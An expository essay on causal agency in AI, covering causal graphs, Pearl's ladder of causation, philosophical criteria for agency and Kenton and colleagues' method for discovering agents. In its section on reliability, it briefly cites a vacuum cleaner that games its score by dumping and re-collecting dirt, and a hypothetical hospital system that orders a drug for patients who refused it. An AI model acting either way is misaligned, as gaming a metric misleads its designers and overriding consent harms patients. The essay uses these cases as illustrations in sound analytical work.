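# Causal agency in AI systems and its bearing on reliable decision-making

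## What causal agency means and the concepts it rests on

Causal agency is the capacity to bring about outcomes by choosing actions because of what they would cause. Every machine causes things, as when a pump moves water or a spam filter keeps messages out of an inbox, but it is much less clear which machines, if any, choose their actions in this way. The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi, in *Climbing the Ladder* (2022), called "whether and how systems achieve causal agency" a fundamental issue within artificial intelligence.

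Moruzzi began by asking how far users of recommender systems and voice assistants are handing over their own role as agents. These systems filter much of the information that people see, and people sometimes trust them as they would a social partner. She tied the question to robust decision-making because she thought the two had a common basis. A system that has learned only which things go together in its data is poorly equipped for a situation unlike any in that data. If it can identify the variables responsible for a change, and represent them in a stable model made of reusable parts, it can apply its knowledge to the new situation. Moruzzi considered much the same ability the mark of an agent, and she set a demanding standard, requiring an agent to reason about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. If she is right, an account of agency is also a guide to building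 decision systems that stay reliable when conditions change. But she concedes that "agency" has no agreed definition.

### A rock, a thermostat and a planner

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a rock blocking a pipe as an example of something that is only accidentally good at producing an outcome. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as any valve, but if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and water would have run past it.

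A thermostat does better than that because it responds to its surroundings, turning on the heater when the room cools. But its response is fixed. If someone rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. They consider the thermostat together with the process that created it to be an agent, because designers who knew about the rebuilt heater would probably have made a different thermostat.

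Now take route-planning software that estimates the arrival time for each road and picks the earliest. Tell it that a bridge has closed and it picks another road, because the old choice would no longer get the driver there. Here the choice depends on what each option would bring about. (Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, and would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.)

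The best-known definition of an agent in computer science does not separate these last two cases. In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot does this with cameras and motors, and a program can do it by receiving keystrokes and displaying text on a screen.

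Many find this too broad. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then "every program is an agent", including one that runs a monthly payroll. They proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. This excludes the payroll program, because its output does not normally change its later input and it stops after one run, but Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that the definition still includes a thermostat.

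Russell and Norvig meant their definition of an agent only as "a tool for analyzing systems". They remark that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given 2 + 2, but that this wouldn't help anyone understand the calculator. That is reasonable for a textbook definition, but it doesn't explain how the thermostat differs from the planner, which depends on what each would do if its actions had other effects. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, therefore treat agency itself as a causal notion, in the sense that a goal-directed system's goals are among the causes of its behaviour.

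### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a sprinkler is on or how green the grass is. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when changing the first, with the rest held fixed, would change the second. In an introduction to causal models, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example that turning on a sprinkler today will make the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow by some other means won't affect whether the sprinkler is on today. The graph therefore has an arrow only from sprinkler to grass, even though the correlation between them is symmetric.

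Behind the arrows stand mechanisms. A *structural causal model* gives each variable $v_i$ a rule

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the variable's parents in the graph (the variables with arrows into it) and $u_i$ for background factors outside the model. An *intervention*, written $do(x)$, removes the rule for the variable $X$, puts the fixed value $x$ in its place, and leaves every other rule alone. On the graph, this cuts the arrows into $X$.

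Observing that $X = x$ leaves the causal links into $X$ intact, so the observed value carries information about whatever produced it. If a sprinkler comes on automatically in dry weather, finding it running is evidence that there has been no rain, unless a neighbour has switched it on for fun.

Kenton and colleagues note that the notation assumes someone has specified how to measure and set each variable. This is easy for "the patient gets the drug", but one can write the formula for "the patient's illness is mild" without having any procedure for making the illness mild.

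### The ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this mathematics, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie named the ladder of causation in *The Book of Why*. The formulas below follow Pearl's 2018 paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

The bottom rung is *association*, or seeing, which concerns $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where one observes $x$. For example, sales records are enough to show that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.

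The next concept is *intervention*, or doing, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, which is the probability of $y$ if one sets $X$ to $x$. Old sales records are not enough to determine what happens if the shop doubles its price, even if the price was once that high, because market conditions may have been different then.

*Counterfactuals*, or imagining, are at the top. The expression $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ is the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

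Answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense), data from a lower rung do not determine the answers to questions on higher rungs. An assumption about the causal structure helps, but more data of the same kind or more computing power does not.

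Researchers disagree about where machine learning sits on the ladder. Pearl put the systems of 2018 almost entirely on the bottom rung, and Moruzzi repeated that judgment in 2022. Bareinboim and colleagues match reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from the results of its own actions) with the second rung in their table of the hierarchy.

### A treatment that looks harmful and helps

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors mostly treat those who seem to need it, so a severely ill patient gets the treatment with probability 0.8 and a mildly ill one with probability 0.2. Assume severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

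| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (0.60) | 100 | 40 (0.40) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 320 (0.80) |
| All | 500 | 330 (0.66) | 500 | 360 (0.72) |

The bottom line favours leaving patients alone, since 72% of the untreated recovered against 66% of the treated. Each of the other two lines favours treatment. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.)

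Write $X$ for treatment, $Y$ for recovery and $Z$ for severity. The graph has arrows from $Z$ to $X$, from $Z$ to $Y$ and from $X$ to $Y$. Seeing and doing then give different sums:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Only the weights differ. Of the patients the doctors treated, 80% had severe cases, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Of the untreated patients, only 20% did, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. This compares a mostly severe group with a mostly mild one.

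An intervention removes the arrow from severity to treatment, so both options apply to the same mix of patients, half severe and half mild. If everyone gets the treatment, the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If nobody does, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.

A system that decides by correlation would therefore stop the treatment and predict that 72% of patients would recover. Only 60% would, compared with the 69% (690 of 1,000) who recovered under the doctors before the system was introduced.

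Whether to look inside the subgroups depends on the causal graph. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but $Z$ is a complication that the treatment tends to cause, so the arrow runs from $X$ to $Z$. Nothing now affects both treatment and recovery, so observing treatment and intervening on it give the same recovery rates, and the treatment does lower recovery from 72% to 66%. The same data therefore support opposite decisions under the two graphs. Pearl notes that the first graph's assumptions have no testable implications, and the same is true of the second because it also has an arrow between every pair of variables. The data therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs, and the knowledge that severity comes before treatment has to come from outside the data.

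Even the right graph is not enough to answer questions on the third rung, such as whether a severe patient who recovered with treatment would have recovered without it. Perhaps, out of every 100 severe patients, 40 recover either way, 20 recover only with the treatment and 40 never recover. Then 40 of the 60 who recover with treatment would have recovered anyway, so the probability that she would have is two thirds. Or perhaps 60 recover only with the treatment and the other 40 only without it, in which case she would not have recovered without it. A perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these two cases, because in both it would find recovery rates of 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without.

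### Regret, robustness and reliability

A *policy* is the rule by which a system maps what it observes, and any goal it has been given, to an action. "Treat nobody" is a policy, and so is "treat severe patients only". *Regret* measures how much worse a policy does than the best one available. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define it as

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

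the expected utility of an optimal policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the policy $\pi$ in use. Count each recovery as one unit of utility. The best policy in the hospital is to treat everyone, at 0.75, so "treat nobody" has a regret of 0.15.

A *distribution shift* is a change, between training and use, in how the environment produces data or outcomes. Richens and Everitt model such shifts as interventions on the environment. Many shifts fit this model, though they grant that some do not fit naturally, such as when new variables appear or when the way cases are selected into the data changes. The treatment example shows why the causal reading is useful. Suppose the doctors start to assign treatment by coin toss. The observed recovery rates become 0.75 for the treated and 0.60 for the untreated, so the correlation between treatment and recovery changes sign, even though the patients, the drug and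 the interventional probabilities are all the same as before.

Other shifts alter the right decision. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some other treatment, and who must decide well without first experimenting on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier drug interacts with the new one, so that mild patients who get both recover at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.9. Treating everyone now yields an overall recovery rate of 0.65, while treating only the severe patients yields 0.70. Treating everyone, which used to be the best policy, now has a regret of 0.05.

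A policy is *robust* for a given goal if it keeps regret low under a stated range of distribution shifts. For example, "treat everyone" has no regret however the share of severe patients changes, but it fails when the drugs interact.

Reliability requires more than robustness. A reliable system dependably does what is wanted, so it must be robust, aim at the intended goal and stay within its authority. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner whose designers score it by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. It can maximise the score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. This machine might have low regret in every building, but it would not do what its designers wanted. A hospital system could pursue recovery, as intended, but exceed its authority by ordering the drug for patients who had refused it. Moruzzi hopes that the study of agency will help people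 build "reliable and flexible decision-making systems", which would take more than robustness.

Causal agency consists of several capacities, and a system might have some without the others. *Choosing actions for their consequences* means that the system would choose differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. *Treating one's own actions as interventions* means judging an action by $P(y \mid do(x))$, rather than by $P(y \mid x)$ as the correlation-driven hospital system did. *Holding a causal model of the world* means having the information needed to predict what changes when something is set from outside, whether that information came from engineers or from training. *Reasoning about what would have happened* means answering third-rung questions, such as how this patient would have fared with the treatment she did not get. *Acting on intentions of one's own* means having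 aims that do not merely reflect those of the system's designers or users.

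## What philosophers require of an agent, and which machines qualify

Philosophers of action have mostly written about healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody doubts, so they have usually tried to distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that with a machine we must first ask whether it can act at all, and criticizes writers on AI because they tend to assume that it can. Philosophers' criteria for agency differ so much that a program can clearly fail one and easily pass another.

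### Beliefs and desires as causes

Donald Davidson's theory of action, which philosophers now call the standard theory, sets a demanding criterion. An event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs and desires both cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry wanted a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believed he could get both at Gus the Barber's. Either desire would have justified the trip, but he went only for the haircut. Davidson argued that the haircut is the real reason because Larry's desire for it, together with his belief that he could get one there, caused him to go. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Some appeal to counterfactuals: Larry would still have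 gone if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

The phrase "in the right way" turned out to be hard to define. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation.

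Some repairs require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would have moved his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, and would have changed his mind if he had noticed that the rope was latched to his hips, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would have opened anyway. This requirement is close to the test that separated the thermostat from the route planner, because it depends on whether the behaviour would change if its effects did. Harry Frankfurt proposed instead that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening. Davidson doubted that anyone could completely spell out the right way.

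Under this theory, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. In 1982, Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have them. That ruled out every animal except humans, but it seems a less decisive objection to chatbots. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that no artificial system of the time qualified. He argued that a machine's internal states represent things only because people have given them that meaning, as they do with a map. This is a good objection to a program whose symbols a programmer wrote by hand. It is weaker against a neural network, because Longin himself describes learning systems as developing their own internal representations and gives little reason to treat these as supplied from outside.

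Davidson's theory may be too strict about what counts as an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, some simple organisms seem to act without having any mental representations. One can keep the theory as an account of intentional agency and allow that there are more basic kinds.

### Norms that come from staying alive

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of minimal agency that even a single cell can satisfy. They define an agent as a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It also actively regulates its exchanges with those surroundings, according to norms that arise from its own conditions for continuing to exist. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, so its swimming succeeds or fails by a standard that nobody had to set for it.

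Barandiaran and colleagues doubted that artificial systems meet these conditions, but Longin thinks they do. He argues that an AI program must distinguish itself from its environment to interact with it, that it uses computational resources when it acts, and that it pursues a goal, such as reducing its errors, because its programmers gave it one. The last argument fails because, by Longin's own summary of the definition, the system must generate its norms itself, which rules out a goal set by its programmers. Failing to meet such a goal also need not threaten the program's existence, as with a chess program that loses every game.

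One might reply that a machine's owners would eventually delete it. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* makes the related point that video recommenders pursue their objective well enough to stay in use. But it also notes that a recommender does nothing to maintain the physical conditions for its existence, as even a bacterium does. Minimal agency therefore requires little intelligence but a great deal of independence.

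### Learning what an action leads to

Fred Dretske argued that learning is what makes something an agent. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heater, but the thermostat did not learn this connection, because engineers built it in.

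Daniel Dennett asked why Dretske requires the connection to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds it unsatisfying to answer only that plants and simple artefacts would otherwise count as agents. He still grants Dretske the requirement, because his own objection is that Dretske's conditions count too many things as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training has linked that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it does not seem to pursue any goal. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but is not an agent.

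AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*. After each picture, the training program supplied the correct label and adjusted the network towards it. The label AlexNet chose had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its output helps determine its next input. To do well, it has to reach situations where good rewards are available, even if the steps leading there bring no reward.

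Butlin's main example is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a quantity $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it corrects its estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

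In an invented game, the player starts beside a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key scores nothing but lets the player open a door, which scores 10 and ends the game. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. When the program first opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for taking the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can't rise above 1. From then on, the program prefers the key, which scores nothing by itself, because the key lets it open the door.

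Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and bases his definition of agency on it. For him, an agent responds differently to different inputs, and the process that produced these responses must include learning and be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that the process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Under this definition, DQN is an agent but AlexNet is not.

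Requiring an agent to learn has some odd results. The route planner that avoids a closed bridge is not an agent by this definition if programmers supplied its map, even though it chooses roads for their consequences. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A game-playing program is still an agent after its developers stop training it, because its past learning explains its outputs.

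Suppose one network learns to play a game by reinforcement learning, and a second is trained by supervised learning on a record of what the first does in every situation. The two networks press the same buttons, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because a goal implies a standard of success and something has to set that standard. Many philosophers of biology hold that the heart's function is to pump because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning similarly preserves actions that contribute to later reward, and that this gives the whole system a goal. The second network only learned to match a record. He accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent either.

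This position is coherent, but it makes "agent" a poor guide to behaviour. Knowing that only one of the two networks was an agent would not help anyone predict what either would do in the recorded situations.

Some reinforcement learners also build a model of which situations follow which actions, and search forward through it before they act. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that these systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on them. Some machines would then come close to meeting the standard theory's conditions for agency.

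In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that philosophers usually mean more than this by a reason. The human brain calculates the outcomes of possible movements in ways that the person can neither experience nor reflect on, and these calculations do not seem to be the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to do it. On his view, forward search alone is not enough for a machine to act for reasons in Davidson's sense. But his objection does not undermine Butlin's description of the machine as comparing actions by their predicted consequences. A later paper, *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026), identifies the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential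 property of an agent.

Language models are a harder case for Butlin's definition. Developers first train them to predict the next word of existing text, and during this training a model's prediction doesn't affect its next input. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, even though each word it produces does become part of its next input when people later use it to write text.

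Many chatbots then go through reinforcement learning, with rewards for responses that people like. Whether this makes them agents under Butlin's definition depends on what counts as a single output, which the definition does not specify. If each word is an output, then each output changes the next input and the reward depends on the whole sequence, as Butlin requires. If the output is a complete response, and each training episode ends after one, then the chatbot, like the slot-machine program, does not qualify.

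### Agency as a useful way to predict

On Dennett's own account, whether a system is an agent depends on neither its history nor its machinery. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses the thing's purpose, and the *intentional stance* uses beliefs and desires attributed to it. Wong explains that we need the design stance for a thermostat, because its behaviour makes sense once we know that its purpose is to regulate the temperature. People use the intentional stance to predict that a mouse will run from a cat, without knowing anything about the mouse's nervous system. Dennett counts a system as an agent if making sense of its behaviour requires the intentional stance.

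By this criterion, a chess program is an agent if the best way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to capture the queen. One worry is that people see agents everywhere. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily saw agency in simple moving geometric shapes. Dennett can answer that something is an agent only if the intentional stance reveals patterns in its behaviour that a purely physical description would miss, even one from a Martian who could calculate the path of every particle.

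Wong does not think this is enough. If investigators looked inside a system and found nothing that could plausibly support agency, people would stop calling it an agent, however well it had passed the behavioural test. This would happen, for example, if a chatbot turned out to be taking its replies from an enormous stored list. Most defenders of the standard theory would agree with Wong, because they think beliefs are real internal states and predicting someone's behaviour is only a way of finding out about them. Dennett's answer may still be good enough for someone who just wants to forecast the chatbot's next reply, but the stored list matters more when the conversation is unlike any the forecaster has seen.

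### Agency in degrees

Dung thinks that no single criterion can do all the work that people want from the word "agent". He replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: having states that the system seeks out in many situations and maintains against disturbance. It has more of this if it calculates the value of an action from the outcomes it expects, instead of only learning which actions tend to pay.
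- *Autonomy*: starting to act without someone's prompt, and relying on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- *Efficacy*: affecting the world without a person to carry out or supervise its actions.
- *Planning*: making decisions that depend on one another over a long period, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- *Intentionality*: acting for reasons in the reflective sense described above.

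Goal-directedness is the basic dimension of agency. Dung follows Dennett in saying that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps to predict or explain its behaviour. All living things have goals in this sense, but tables and pocket calculators do not. A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Among systems with some goal-directedness, one has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In many cases, neither of two systems will have more agency than the other.

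The argument for treating agency as a matter of degree is that all-or-nothing definitions lose information. Longin had already complained that strict definitions exclude every artificial system and loose ones include them all, so neither can describe how a diagnostic program differs from a humanoid robot. Crook instead scores a video recommender on several dimensions. It is high on goal-directedness and moderate to high on flexibility, but very low on embodiment and on reflection about its own goals. People mostly recognise agents by bodies and self-propelled movement, so they may not notice that such a system is pursuing an objective at odds with their own.

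Crook uses eight dimensions, only some of which match Dung's. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea proposes mechanisms for keeping a system's representations coherent as a further dimension, because a system with many ways of choosing actions may undo with one what it was trying to achieve with another. A profile therefore doesn't remove the problem of definition, since someone still has to decide which dimensions to include.

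In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reject the idea of measuring how much agency a system has. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, and that the attribution can change with the observer and the context. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot treated it as an agent and others did not. On their view, it would be a mistake to ask how much agency the chatbot itself had. They also point out that talk of increasingly "agentic" products can help companies shift blame for harm onto their software.

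Dung's reply would be that one can test for his dimensions. Psychologists, for example, train an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and then see whether the animal stops working for it. An animal that stops at once was acting for the outcome, while one that carries on was acting from habit. The result doesn't depend on who is watching. Timaite and Castelle are right that whether people *hold* a system accountable is a social matter, and their warning about blame stands whatever agency is. But the game player prefers the key to the coin whether or not anyone calls it an agent. (Some researchers also argue, on different grounds, that agency depends on the frame of reference from which one describes a system.)

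### Do present systems only imitate agency?

Wong's doubt is more basic. Dung assumes that artificial agents are possible because a definition that excluded them could not explain how artificial systems differ. This is a reason to want a definition that includes them, but Wong would say it gives no evidence that any machine meets it. He sees serious faults in both ways of looking for evidence. Checking machines for the internal structure of known agents can wrongly exclude agents that are built differently, and observing behaviour can mislead. Wong recommends using both methods together.

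Wong found mixed evidence on whether ChatGPT is an agent. In experiments by Jones and Bergen, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. ChatGPT's training also included reinforcement learning, which Wong took as some evidence that it had goals. But he counted its poor results on tests of abstract reasoning, such as François Chollet's visual puzzles, as evidence against agency. He argued that general abilities in humans and higher animals depend on more specific ones, which ChatGPT seemed to lack.

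Later language models have done much better on Chollet's original puzzles, so a sceptic now needs a different example of an ability they lack. Their better results do not prove that they are agents, since solving puzzles is not the same as acting. Wong also argues that nobody understands well how training produces these models' abilities, and this is still true.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, go further and deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. Their model of an agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. AI systems, they argue, optimise objectives that other people have set, and they cannot learn from experience as it happens. Any goals that they appear to have are therefore an illusion created by their design. (The argument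 does not depend on consciousness, which Formosa and colleagues do not require for basic agency.)

The objection that a game-playing program did not choose its objective is weaker than it seems, because a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. Natural selection produced the bacterium's tendencies, much as training produces the program's. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival is good for the bacterium, while nothing in the game is good for the program. That difference is real, and Barandiaran and colleagues built their definition of agency on it, but someone who shares Butlin's view of goals will accept the difference and still call the program an agent.

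The complaint about learning rests partly on the fact that many language models do not change their internal parameters while people use them. But a model that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another command has adjusted to its situation, at least for the length of the task. Formosa and colleagues would need to explain why only a lasting change counts.

They make a stronger case about what they call full autonomy, which requires the ability to examine and revise one's own values. They compare present systems to people who grew up under oppression and absorbed values that others imposed on them. This standard is much higher than the one the bacterium meets, and it matters mainly for responsibility.

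Formosa and colleagues also cite Luciano Floridi, who in 2023 described large language models as "agency without intelligence". The citation fits oddly into their argument, because Floridi grants the models the agency that they deny. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, he had required only that an agent interact with its environment, act without constant direction and adapt its behaviour through experience. Wong notes that most theories of agency require some kind of understanding, because they hold that agents act for reasons. Floridi has the stronger position on agency in general, because if a bacterium can be an agent without understanding anything, then understanding is not necessary. But this also means that a chatbot can be an agent in Floridi's sense whether or not it acts for reasons.

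### Four systems compared

The table applies the criteria to a thermostat, a trained game player such as DQN, a chatbot that only produces text, and a language model that uses tools, for example to edit files and run programs over many steps. "Minimal agency" follows the strict reading of Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires a system's norms to come from its own survival.

| | Standard theory | Minimal agency | Butlin's definition | Intentional stance | Dung's dimensions |
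|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No, it has not learned | No, its design explains it | Borderline goal-directedness, no planning |
| Game player | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Goals, autonomy and some planning; low efficacy |
| Chatbot | Disputed | No | Depends on its training and on what counts as one output | Usually yes | Goals, but little autonomy and no efficacy |
| Model with tools | Disputed | No | Yes, if it learned from rewards over many steps | Yes | Goals, planning and efficacy; autonomy varies |

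Some of these verdicts depend on checkable facts. To apply Butlin's definition to a model with tools, one can check its training history to see whether its actions changed its later inputs and whether rewards covered the whole sequence. If its developers only trained it to copy records of people using computers, it is not an agent by that definition, however capable it is. The model with tools also has more efficacy than the chatbot because it can, for example, delete a file itself, while the chatbot can only suggest that a person delete it.

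The column for minimal agency is different because better planning or longer tasks would not change any of its entries. None of the four systems acts to keep itself in existence. Whether that matters depends on how we define agency, as does whether a perfect copy of an agent is an agent.

Whether a machine qualifies as an agent under the standard theory depends on how the machine works and on what counts as a belief. DQN stores a value for each action and has no separate representation of the outcome, so it is hard to find anything in it resembling a belief about what the action will achieve. Language models do have internal states that carry information about the world, but philosophers disagree about what would make such a state a belief, and inspecting the model more closely will not by itself settle that disagreement.

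If someone swapped the game player's left and right buttons after training, it would keep choosing "left" in the same situations and move the wrong way. Butlin would still call it an agent. None of the five columns records this behavior.

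## Choosing actions for their consequences: a causal test for agents

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A game-playing system that keeps pressing "left" after someone swaps its buttons fails this test. A person would make mistakes for a few seconds and then start pressing the other button.

To apply this definition, an experimenter has to change what a system's actions do, give it a chance to learn this, and see whether its policy changes. Watching the system succeed is not enough. Kenton and colleagues developed a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to produce a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to.

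### Mechanisms as variables

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so with probability $p = 0.75$ the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility $U$ of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so the causal graph is $D \to X \to U$.

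Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Going left succeeds the other 30% of the time.

A *mechanised causal graph* makes variables of $p$ and $q$, which an ordinary causal graph treats as fixed numbers. Every ordinary variable gets one additional parent, its *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its other parents. Here $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy.

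Arrows can now run between mechanisms. Where no agent is involved, there are usually none. The way air temperature depends on altitude is the same in Peru as in the Netherlands, however much high ground each country has, and many methods in causal machine learning assume this kind of independence. An agent breaks the assumption, because its policy depends on how the rest of the world works. If someone moves the cheese and the mouse learns of it, the mouse changes sides:

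| Chance of moving as intended ($p$) | Chance the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Success going right | Success going left | An informed mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row, the cheese hasn't moved, but the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. It therefore does best to aim away from the cheese. In the last row, the two changes cancel out.

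The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. Suppose it plays hundreds of rounds and can learn from earlier ones. Changing the cheese's usual place for all rounds is an intervention on $\tilde{U}$, and the mouse can adjust to it. Picking the mouse up in one late round and putting it on the left is an intervention on $X$. We can't learn from this whether the mouse is an agent, because it had no opportunity to change its policy.

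### From experiments to a diagram of agents

The procedure has four steps.

1. *Find the arrows.* Fix every variable except two, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if its distribution changes. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms. With the mouse, this produces arrows into the policy from both the ice and the cheese.
2. *Separate goals from means.* Cut a variable off from its effects and see whether the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up, then changes in the ice no longer affect its policy. The mouse wanted to be on the right only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the policy still responds to it.
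3. *Check that the policy responds for the sake of its effects.* Cut the choice off from its effects, for example with a floor that carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese should then make no difference to the policy.
4. *Label the variables.* An arrow between mechanisms that passes both of these checks runs from a utility to a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

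Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram if five assumptions hold. The most demanding is that agents choose optimally after every intervention, so the procedure could miss a mouse that learns slowly or favours the right-hand side out of habit. Another assumption is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way, which is realistic for a computer simulation but hardly for a city. The procedure also wrongly merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share a goal.

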